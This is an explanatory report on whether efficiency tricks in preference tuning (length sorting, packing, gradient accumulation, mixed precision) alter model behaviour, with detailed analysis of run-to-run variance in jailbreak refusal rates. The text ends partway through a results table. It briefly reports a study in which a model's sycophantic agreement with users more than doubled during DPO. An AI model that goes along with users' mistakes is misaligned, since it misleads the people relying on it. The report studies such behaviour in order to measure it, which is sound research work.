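# Do training-efficiency tricks change what preference-tuned language models learn?

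## What the tricks are and what "neutral" could mean

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which responses are better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it shapes much of what users notice, including tone, length, helpfulness, and whether the model refuses a dangerous request. Preference tuning takes a lot of computation, so engineers use a few standard tricks to speed it up or fit it into less memory. They sort examples by length, pack several into one sequence, split large batches into pieces, and compute with 16-bit numbers. Most people who use these tricks regard them as neutral, meaning roughly that the finished model is the same as it would have been without them. But "the same" can mean quite different things, and a trick may be neutral in only some of those senses.

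### How a model is tuned

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until these probabilities fit a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model was trained on, lists supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as three widely used methods for this further training.

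Developers often apply them in that order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with public training data, describes a recipe for reasoning models that uses about 2.3 million examples in SFT, 200,000 preference pairs in DPO and 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning.

In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses. Each example is a prompt with a good response. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of that response, averaged over tokens.

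A DPO example has a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training library, illustrates the format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen ending "blue" and the rejected ending "green". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method to replace a longer procedure. Developers had until then fitted a separate reward model to human judgements, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward without letting it drift far from its starting point. DPO does the job with one loss. For a single preference pair it is

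$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and the loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\Delta(y)$ is positive if the model in training gives the response $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one.
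- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls drift from the reference. The larger it is, the smaller the drift that already satisfies the loss.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

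The expression inside $\sigma$, called the margin, measures how much more the model has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one since training began. The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which $\sigma$ of the margin is the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the probability is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

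The gradient, which gives the direction for changing the weights, raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also scales each pair's contribution by how badly the model currently ranks the two responses. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the weights. A pair's influence therefore depends on when it appears in training, which is one reason to suspect that data order could matter.

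Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes during training. A reward model, another language model or an automatic checker scores them. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper). The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is assigned to every token of the answer, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

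*Olmo 3* leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division has the drawback of giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

### What the four tricks do

Training changes the weights in discrete updates called optimizer steps. The examples that contribute to one update form a batch, which consists of one or more micro-batches. A micro-batch is the group of examples that a processor handles in one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The sequences in a micro-batch must have equal length because they are stored as a rectangular block of numbers, so the software extends the shorter ones with meaningless tokens called padding. Padding adds nothing to the loss, but the processor still spends time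 on it.

Length-sorted batching puts examples of similar length together. Suppose four responses of 100, 120, 900 and 1,000 tokens are split into micro-batches of two. If the 100-token response is paired with the 1,000-token one, and the 120-token response with the 900-token one, the processor handles 3,800 positions, of which 2,120 hold real tokens and the rest are padding. Sorting the responses by length reduces the total to 2,240 positions. When several processors work in parallel, sorting also reduces the time that those with short examples spend waiting for the one with the longest.

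Packing joins several examples into one long sequence, so that little or no padding remains. An attention mask, a table of which tokens may influence which, can stop the examples from influencing one another. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) describes a variant for DPO in which the prompt appears once, followed by both responses, and neither response can influence the other. This variant made training a 72-billion-parameter model 1.53 times as fast. Sorting by length made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast. Cho measured time and memory but did not compare how the tuned models behaved.

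Gradient accumulation saves memory. The trainer computes gradients for several micro-batches in turn, adds them up, and only then takes an optimizer step. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a processor that can hold 8 examples trains with a batch of 32 by going through 4 micro-batches. This is no faster than processing all 32 examples at once, but it works on hardware that cannot hold them all.

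Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic in 16 bits while keeping sensitive quantities, often including a master copy of the weights, in 32 bits. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and current processors multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls mixed precision the default way to scale up training on NVIDIA's processors and credits it with large savings at "minimal accuracy loss". The field typically reports neutrality this way, with an accuracy score as the evidence.

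### Number formats and the order of a sum

A floating-point number has one sign bit, exponent bits that set its order of magnitude, and mantissa bits that set its digits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the layouts of the three formats that matter here. The values in the last column follow from the number of mantissa bits.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
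|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 23 bits | about 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 7 bits | about 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

Bfloat16 covers the range of float32 with far fewer digits of precision. Float16 has more digits than bfloat16 but a much smaller range. Both are coarse enough to round 1.00012 to exactly 1, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*.

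The order of a sum matters because every addition rounds its result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043. That is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number bfloat16 can hold, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In float32 the two orders agree for these three numbers, though for others even float32 gives different last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a more extreme example by adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in float16. From left to right the sum is 1. If the second and third numbers are added first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0.

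Training consists largely of long sums, inside matrix multiplications and across the gradients of many examples. A graphics processor splits each sum into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), how software libraries split a sum depends partly on the shape of the data. Sorting, packing and accumulation all change that shape, so each can change how sums are split and rounded even where the formula stays the same.

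Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, pretrained a model of about a billion parameters so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware and get identical bits. On six machines, their training ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary code. The "deterministic mode" of common training software slows training less, but it guarantees only that the same computation gives the same result on the same machine. That guarantee no longer applies once a trick has changed the computation.

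### Three meanings of "neutral"

In one sense, a trick is neutral if it doesn't change the mathematics of training, so that with exact arithmetic and the same data, the weights after every optimizer step would be the same with or without it. Hugging Face claims this for gradient accumulation, which it says gives the "same update" as a batch four times as large. That is true if the trainer divides the summed loss by the right number, which takes some care when micro-batches contain different numbers of tokens. Packing can also meet this standard if the mask keeps the examples apart, position numbers restart for each example, and every batch still holds the same examples. Length-sorted batching cannot meet it, because it changes which examples share an update. Mixed precision keeps the same formula but changes the numbers that go through it, so we cannot assume exact arithmetic when judging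 it.

This kind of neutrality takes the least work to establish, because an engineer can check the mathematics with a derivation and a short test on one batch. It does not guarantee the same weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made SFT about three times faster with a change that affected only the order and grouping of bfloat16 sums. In their short tests, even two runs with identical settings and seed had different losses from the third step on.

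A trick can be called neutral if models trained with it have the same distribution of outcomes over seeds as models trained without it. This is more reasonable than requiring the trick to reproduce one particular model, since the post-training seed sets the order of the examples and two runs of the same recipe can already differ. Length-sorted batching could be neutral in this sense even though it is not mathematically neutral. The whole distribution matters because a trick might leave the average refusal rate unchanged but make unusually compliant models more common, and a developer who trains one model gets a single draw from that distribution. Checking for this takes several runs with the trick and several without, which few developers pay for.

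Behavioural neutrality is narrower because it covers only chosen behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, or resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistake. Evaluators set an equivalence margin for each behaviour before the test, say two percentage points, and the trick is neutral on that behaviour if the difference falls within the margin. A trick that makes answers a little longer but leaves refusals unchanged is neutral on refusals, even though it changes the distribution of outcomes. A trick that leaves the distribution of models unchanged is neutral on every behaviour. A test that finds no significant difference does not establish behavioural neutrality, since a small test can miss a large effect.

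Behavioural neutrality is the relevant standard for anyone deciding whether to use a trick on a model that must refuse reliably. If a trick leaves the mathematics identical, that is good supporting evidence of behavioural neutrality, because only rounding could still change the model's behaviour. This reasoning doesn't apply to length sorting, which does change the mathematics.

### Why a flat loss curve does not settle the question

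The usual evidence that a trick is neutral is that it barely changes the loss curve or the average benchmark score. Both are averages over many kinds of prompts, and safety prompts are a small part of the mix. In *Olmo 3*, the sources listed under safety supply about 4% of the SFT examples and 6% of the DPO prompts.

Suppose that a DPO dataset has the same 6% share, that the chosen response to each safety prompt is a refusal, and that a trick has the following effect on the loss (the losses are invented):

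| Pairs | Share of data | Loss without the trick | Loss with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6% | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| All others | 94% | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| Mean | 100% | 0.488 | 0.488 |

The mean loss is the same to three decimals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a loss of 0.300 on a pair corresponds to a 74% probability for the chosen response, and a loss of 0.600 to 55%. That probability was 50% before DPO, so on the safety pairs the language model has lost most of what DPO taught it. On all the other pairs, the probability has gone from 61% to 62%.

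The damage can go unnoticed even if the cancellation is not exact. If the other pairs had stayed at 0.500, the mean would have risen by 0.018. When individual pair losses vary by about 0.4, the mean of a 32-pair batch varies by about 0.07 between steps, so that rise is easy to overlook. About one such batch in seven contains no safety pairs if the data are shuffled. Averaging over hundreds of steps would reveal the rise, but for a class that makes up one in a thousand prompts, the same damage would raise the mean by only 0.0003.

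Plotting the loss on safety pairs separately would catch the damage in this example, and it takes almost no extra work. It would still miss some differences between models, because the DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. For example, one model might raise the log-probability of a refusal by 5 relative to the reference and leave the harmful answer unchanged, while another lowers the refusal by 5 and the harmful answer by 10. The margin is $5\beta$ in both cases and the loss is identical, yet the first model gives that refusal a probability about 22,000 times as high as the second does. The second model has moved probability away from both responses and towards other text, which may or may not be a refusal. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin more by pushing the rejected response down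 than by raising the chosen one.

The other quantities that Hugging Face's trainer records by default have the same limitation. They include the margin, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, the log-probabilities of both responses and the size of the gradient. The log-probabilities would distinguish the two models above, but the trainer computes all of these quantities on responses already in the dataset, without having the model write its own answer.

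A model's behaviour can change a lot in ways that can't be identified from any of these quantities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or how often it goes along with what a user says, more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The preference data caused the increase and no efficiency trick was involved, but the researchers found the change by measuring the model's answers.

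## How much runs of the same recipe differ

The usual test of a trick is to train one model with it and one without. The two models would differ a little even if the trick had no effect, because example order and rounding can vary from run to run. A comparison can only detect effects that can be distinguished from this run-to-run spread. The most detailed measurements of the spread in refusals come from a study of 150 safety-tuned models that Chang and colleagues published in October 2026. Their main aim was to find out whether two pretraining runs on the same text produce models with the same weaknesses, but their design also isolates the effect of example order in SFT and DPO.

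### The 150 models

The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection that includes one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 mixtures of text. Each mixture has three pretraining runs with different seeds, which makes 75 base models. Chang and colleagues put every base model through SFT and DPO twice, using a different post-training seed each time.

Post-training followed a published recipe from the research institute Ai2. SFT made two passes over about 866,000 examples, 13% of them from safety datasets, and DPO made one pass over about 378,000 preference pairs. The post-training seed controlled only the order of the examples in both stages, so two models built on the same base model differ only because of example order and hardware rounding.

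The researchers tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, each of which wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusals. They collected 20 responses per prompt at temperature 1, which means the model draws each token with the probability it has computed. An automatic judge called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses to that prompt that are not refusals.

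Two models can differ in which prompts they comply with or in how often they comply overall. Chang and colleagues measured the first by correlating the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, and the second by comparing their mean rates. The correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift, so a model that complied exactly five points more often on every prompt would still have a correlation of 1 with the original.

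### Correcting the correlation for sampling noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate on a prompt is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

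Here $r$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are their reliabilities. A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of it, each with 20 responses per prompt.

To estimate reliability without collecting more responses, the researchers split each model's 20 responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and correlated the two. Because ten responses are noisier than twenty, the researchers scaled the half-sample correlation $h$ up with the Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$. A typical half-sample correlation for these models, 0.896, gives a reliability of 0.945. For one mixture of text, models that differed only in post-training seed had an average measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by 0.945 to correct for the noise gives 0.984.

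The corrected value is an estimate, so it can be slightly above 1 by chance. The correction also does not remove the judge's errors, because the formula only accounts for noise that differs between the two halves.

### What example order changes

The corrected correlation averaged 0.984 across all 75 pairs that shared a base model, and no pair fell below 0.966. Models from different pretraining runs on the same text correlated at 0.811, and models pretrained on different text correlated at 0.779. So reordering the fine-tuning examples left a model's weak spots nearly the same, while repeating the pretraining with a new seed changed many of them.

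Any two models will agree to some degree, because some attacks work on almost every model and models almost always refuse some requests. To check whether this explains the high figure, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 attack templates (reusable wrappers) with 300 harmful requests. They estimated the average effect of each template and each request, subtracted both, and correlated what remained. The correlation was still 0.946 between models that differed only in post-training seed, but it fell to 0.421 between pretraining runs on the same text.

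Example order had a clearer effect on the overall level of compliance. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' mean non-refusal rates into three parts. The pretraining text accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%. These shares depend on how much the pretraining varied, so an engineer who fine-tunes a single base model learns more from the standard deviations in percentage points:

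| Prompts and judge | Pretraining text | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard (a second automatic judge) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Harmless prompts, WildGuard | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The post-training seed contributes about 2 points in every row, although the other two columns vary considerably. Individual models can differ by more than that. Chang and colleagues post-trained one base model with four different seeds, and the resulting models complied with 46.9% to 51.2% of jailbreak attempts. They answered 56.6% to 64.2% of harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake. The model that complied with the most jailbreaks also answered the most harmless prompts, as we would expect if example order mainly affects a model's general readiness to comply.

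Statistics that depend on a maximum or a cut-off are less stable than the rates they are calculated from. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same text. Many of the changes between post-training seeds probably occurred because the top templates had similar success rates, each measured on only 5 to 24 prompts. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed under a new post-training seed only 2.2% of the time.

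The same thing happens with single prompts. When a prompt got past one model at least 90% of the time, it did the same on the counterpart in 75% of cases. But Chang and colleagues found only one combination, out of 240,825 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models, where the rate was at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other. A list of "prompts that break this model" will therefore change noticeably between runs even when the underlying rates have barely changed.

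### How far the judge was off

WildGuard made many mistakes on these prompts, nearly all of them refusals that it labelled as non-refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses from across the 150 models by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. They counted about 30% of the responses as non-refusals, against 55% for WildGuard. WildGuard flagged 98% of the real non-refusals, but only 53% of the responses it flagged were real non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowers the mean non-refusal rate over all the models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

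The judge's error matters less for comparisons between runs. If its error rate is the same for every model, the correction shrinks the differences between models by the same factor as the mean. The standard deviation across post-training seeds would fall from 2.1 points to about 1.1, around a corrected mean of 27.8%, so the relative spread would not change. The researchers found no sign that the judge's precision depended on the pretraining text, but with about 16 hand-labelled responses per mixture, they could have missed a large difference.

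If a trick changed how a model words its refusals, the judge's error rate could change too, and an evaluator would see a difference in refusal rates that did not exist.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Fixing the seed removes the variation from example order but not from the hardware's rounding. Chang and colleagues measured the remaining variation while checking their training code on OLMo 2 1B, a model that Ai2 had already post-trained with the same recipe. Starting from one SFT model, they ran DPO twice with the first seed (the second time is the repeat run) and once with each of two other seeds. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused on seven public test sets, with differences calculated from the unrounded rates.

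| Test set | First run | Repeat run | Two other DPO seeds | Change in repeat run | Largest difference among the three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, without jailbreaks | 64.6 | 65.0 | 61.6, 62.8 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks | 55.6 | 54.1 | 49.9, 50.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| OR-Bench (harmless but alarming) | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7, 30.9 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 71.6 | 71.1 | 67.4, 70.1 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
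| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3, 89.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised, harmful and harmless) | 52.9 | 52.8 | 46.6, 48.1 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless) | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.2, 37.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The repeat run stayed within 1.6 points of the first run on every test set, and the two correlated at 0.997 prompt by prompt. When only the order of the preference pairs changed, the largest difference on each test set was between 2.8 and 7.6 points, and the correlations were between 0.981 and 0.989. The last column somewhat overstates the difference to expect between two random seeds, because it reports the largest of three differences. Even so, example order clearly mattered more than rounding in this stage.

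Both of the other seeds produced models that refused less than the first run on all seven test sets. If example order shifts how readily a model refuses in general, a single unusual run can move all seven results together, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. An engineer who saw the same pattern after switching on a trick would probably still attribute it to the trick, because seven benchmarks agree.

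The repeat run covers only DPO, and there are signs that small differences from SFT can grow during DPO. Chang and colleagues also repeated Ai2's SFT on their own machines with the same seed. The refusal rates of their SFT model and Ai2's differed by at most 0.8 points on every test set. After DPO with the same seed from each model, the refusal rates on WildJailbreak were 52.9% and 57.1%, a difference of 4.2 points.

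In another check, repeating both stages on a DataDecide base model gave results within 3 points of the first run on every test set. These are only a few pairs of runs, so they don't establish 1.6 points as a general upper limit on the effect of rounding.

The same check shows the risk of setting a tolerance before measuring how much runs differ. Chang and colleagues decided in advance that their finished model should match Ai2's refusal rates within 3 points on every test set, but it missed on WildJailbreak by 5.2 points. Their own two post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on that test set, and the second seed would have missed on three test sets, by up to 10.8 points. When they ran DPO from Ai2's SFT model with Ai2's seed, the result agreed with Ai2's within 1.0 point on every test set.

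### How identical runs drift apart

Two SFT runs with the same settings and seed already have different losses at the third step (see the previous section). The order of additions can change between runs, both in the backward pass of attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) and when gradients are summed across processors. Because rounding depends on that order, the updated weights can differ slightly, and the difference affects every later step.

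Chang and colleagues followed this more closely in pretraining, starting three runs from identical weights with the same data order. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same kind of processor. The weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% by step 100, more than 7,000 times as much. Sharing a machine made little difference. The logged loss, printed to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so two runs can look identical in a log for a while after their weights have diverged.

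Over a full pretraining run the small difference becomes a large one. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. At the end, the weights of each new model lay about 94% as far from the original's as the weights of two runs with different seeds lie from each other. The researchers then gave the original and both reruns the same SFT and DPO and tested them on the jailbreak prompts:

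| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model itself | 0.985 |
| The pretraining text and seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| The pretraining text only | 0.814 |

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed thus gave a model whose weak spots differed nearly as much as if the seed had changed. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, did not make models detectably more similar than sharing neither. These differences barely showed in the loss. The two reruns finished with losses of 2.649 and 2.652 on held-out text, yet the models built on them correlated at only 0.851.

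Post-training runs stay much closer together. When Chang and colleagues repeated both SFT and DPO with the same seed, the final weights were 6.4 units apart, against 34.3 for a new post-training seed. Post-training runs likely stay closer because fine-tuning makes small changes to a trained model, whereas pretraining starts from random weights, but they did not test this explanation. Anyone testing a fine-tuning trick should start both arms from the same pretrained checkpoint, because a second checkpoint from the same pretraining recipe would add far more variation than the trick is likely to cause. The result may not hold for other checkpoints.

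All of these models are small by current standards. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where models that differed only in post-training seed correlated at 0.988 and 0.981. They did not test larger models, and they used a single family of pretraining runs.

### Fine-tuning seeds in an ordinary adaptation task

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), measured the spread in a setting closer to what many application developers do. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed all safety-related questions. They trained five models with different seeds for each combination of model and dataset, saved each model after each of five passes over the data, and tested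 it on 440 unsafe requests. Their harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfils.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over one of the datasets, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Part of this range comes from sampling, because Fraser and colleagues scored one response per request at temperature 0.7. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, sampling alone contributes a standard error of at most 2 points, and five measurements with that error would span about 4.6 points on average. The observed range of 9 points is about twice that, but it is also the largest among many settings, so it is partly due to luck and doesn't show the typical effect of a seed. The spread may also differ for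 the models of Chang and colleagues, because those models were learning to refuse during training, while these were losing their refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also found that, on average over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were somewhat more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0. But the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed could have found the opposite.

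### Variation when one model answers again

The same model can also refuse a request once and comply with it another time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a language model labeled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, so some of the variation was only between those two labels.

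At temperature 1, a model's five answers to the same request received different labels for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer, this fell to 5% to 12%. Some of the remaining variation was noise from the judge. One model produced identical text all five times for 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. Those 154 were only 17.6% of all requests, so much of the rest of the variation probably came from hardware rounding.

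Rounding varies at this stage because a processor usually handles several requests at once, and the other requests in the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities by running the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. This is partly because a small rounding shift $\delta$ in a token's log-odds changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 25 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Rounding is therefore especially likely to change the response when the model is nearly evenly split between refusing and complying. Larsen's data fit this, since requests that models complied with more often also had less stable labels.

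These flips are a serious problem for a claim about one prompt, but much less so for an average over thousands. In the study by Chang and colleagues, sampling contributed only 0.15 points to the standard deviation of a model's mean non-refusal rate, because the mean covered 3,212 prompts with 20 responses each. With one response per prompt, it would have contributed about 0.7 points, still well below the 2.1 points from the post-training seed. An evaluator can make the sampling error as small as desired by collecting more responses, but this doesn't reduce the variation from the seed, because every response comes from the same trained model.

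### What one run per setting can show

The error bar on a benchmark score usually accounts for the choice of prompts, the sampling of responses, or both. It shows how precisely one model was measured, but not how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. Two models can therefore differ "significantly" by that standard even when the only difference in their training was the order of the examples.

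If each run's mean non-refusal rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, based on the figures from Chang and colleagues, then the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $2.1 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 3 points. Assuming a normal distribution, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time, and by more than 6 points about one time in twenty. A 4-point drop in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that a trick does harm.

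A difference close to zero is also weak evidence that the trick is safe. If the trick really raises the non-refusal rate by 4 points, then by the same calculation a comparison with one run per setting would show a difference of less than 1 point about one time in nine. More runs per setting reduce both kinds of error, and the number needed depends on the equivalence margin.

Chang and colleagues observed such errors when they compared mixtures of pretraining text. For each pair of mixtures, they checked whether comparing one model from each gave the same ranking as comparing the averages over all six models per mixture. The ranking was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% of those where the averages differed by at least 2 points. Much of that noise came from the pretraining runs, so a comparison of fine-tuning tricks on a fixed base model should be less noisy, but the post-training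 seed would still add some variation.

The expected noise also depends on what the trick changes. Some tricks keep every example in the same batch and change only how the hardware rounds. In that case, runs with and without the trick that share a seed differ about as much as a run and its repeat, which was 1.6 points or less in the DPO test. A larger difference would be a reason to check the code for a mistake, although the larger gap after the repeated SFT suggests that 1.6 points is not a strict limit. Length-sorted batching changes the data order even when the runs share a seed, so their difference also includes the full effect of a new order, which reached 7.6 points in the same test without any trick.

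## Batches sorted by length

Length-sorted batching changes which examples contribute to the same update, so only experiments can show whether it is harmless. For fine-tuned language models, the evidence that it is harmless comes mostly from one 2024 study of SFT. Later work on DPO cites that study instead of running a new test.

### How a sampler fills the batches

The sampler is the part of the training software that chooses the examples for each batch. *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.length_grouped_sampler*, a documentation page for a current NVIDIA training library, describes a strict form of sorting. The sampler ranks the whole dataset by length, cuts the ranking into batch-sized groups, and shuffles the order of the groups on every pass over the data. With 100,000 examples and batches of 32, this gives 3,125 groups. Because only the order of the groups changes, each example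 is batched with the same others on every pass. A very short example is never in the same group as a long one. If several processors train together, each gets a group from the same part of the ranking at the same time, so none waits long for the others.

An early version of the sampler in Hugging Face's Transformers library sorts more loosely. It works in four steps:

1. Shuffle the whole dataset.
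2. Cut it into chunks of up to 50 batches (1,600 examples if the batch size is 32).
3. Sort each chunk from longest to shortest.
4. Join the chunks without shuffling again.

Here, examples are randomly assigned to chunks, so each example is grouped with different ones on every pass. Each chunk is sorted from longest to shortest, so lengths fall steadily for 50 batches, then jump back up when the next chunk begins. Each batch still covers only about 2% of the length ranking in its chunk, so its examples are nearly as uniform in length as under strict sorting.

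Gradient accumulation can reverse which form is stricter. If an update adds up 12 micro-batches, the strict form takes them from 12 random places in the length ranking, so the update mixes short and long examples. Under the looser form, the 12 micro-batches are neighbours in a sorted chunk, and if the engineer gave the sampler the micro-batch size, the update covers only about a quarter of the length range. How mixed an update is therefore depends on both the sampler and the accumulation setting, and an engineer can't tell it from the option's name.

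Sorting also makes the loss curve harder to read. In *Final tweaks*, a code change to an early project for fine-tuning Llama models, a note beside the sorting option reads "faster, but produces an odd training loss curve". This is probably because the average loss depends on length, so the curve rises and falls as batch length changes, even if the model is learning normally.

### What LongAlign measured

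In *LongAlign*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) compared random and sorted batches while teaching models to follow instructions about very long documents. For SFT, they used 10,000 examples of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, which the language model Claude 2.1 had written from books, papers, code and other texts. They added about 76,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, to preserve ordinary chat ability. Most of the combined examples were short and a small share were much longer, which is when random batches waste the most time.

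Bai and colleagues ran the comparison on two base models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama-2-7B, which they had first adapted to read 64,000 tokens. Each batch held 8 examples, one per processor, and each update combined 12 batches, or 96 examples. Training made two passes over the data. In the published conference version, they reported that sorting cut training time from 45.4 to 19.1 hours for ChatGLM3 and from 67.2 to 23.3 hours for Llama.

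The table gives the test scores. LongBench-Chat and MT-Bench use a 1-to-10 scale, and the other tests use a 0-to-100 scale.

| Test | ChatGLM3, random | ChatGLM3, sorted | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat (instructions about long texts) | 5.87 | 5.40 | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| Questions on one long document | 65.4 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Questions on several documents | 45.0 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
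| Summaries | 44.8 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| MT-Bench (short conversations) | 5.61 | 5.76 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| ARC (science questions) | 50.7 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 74.7 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.8 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 48.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.0 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

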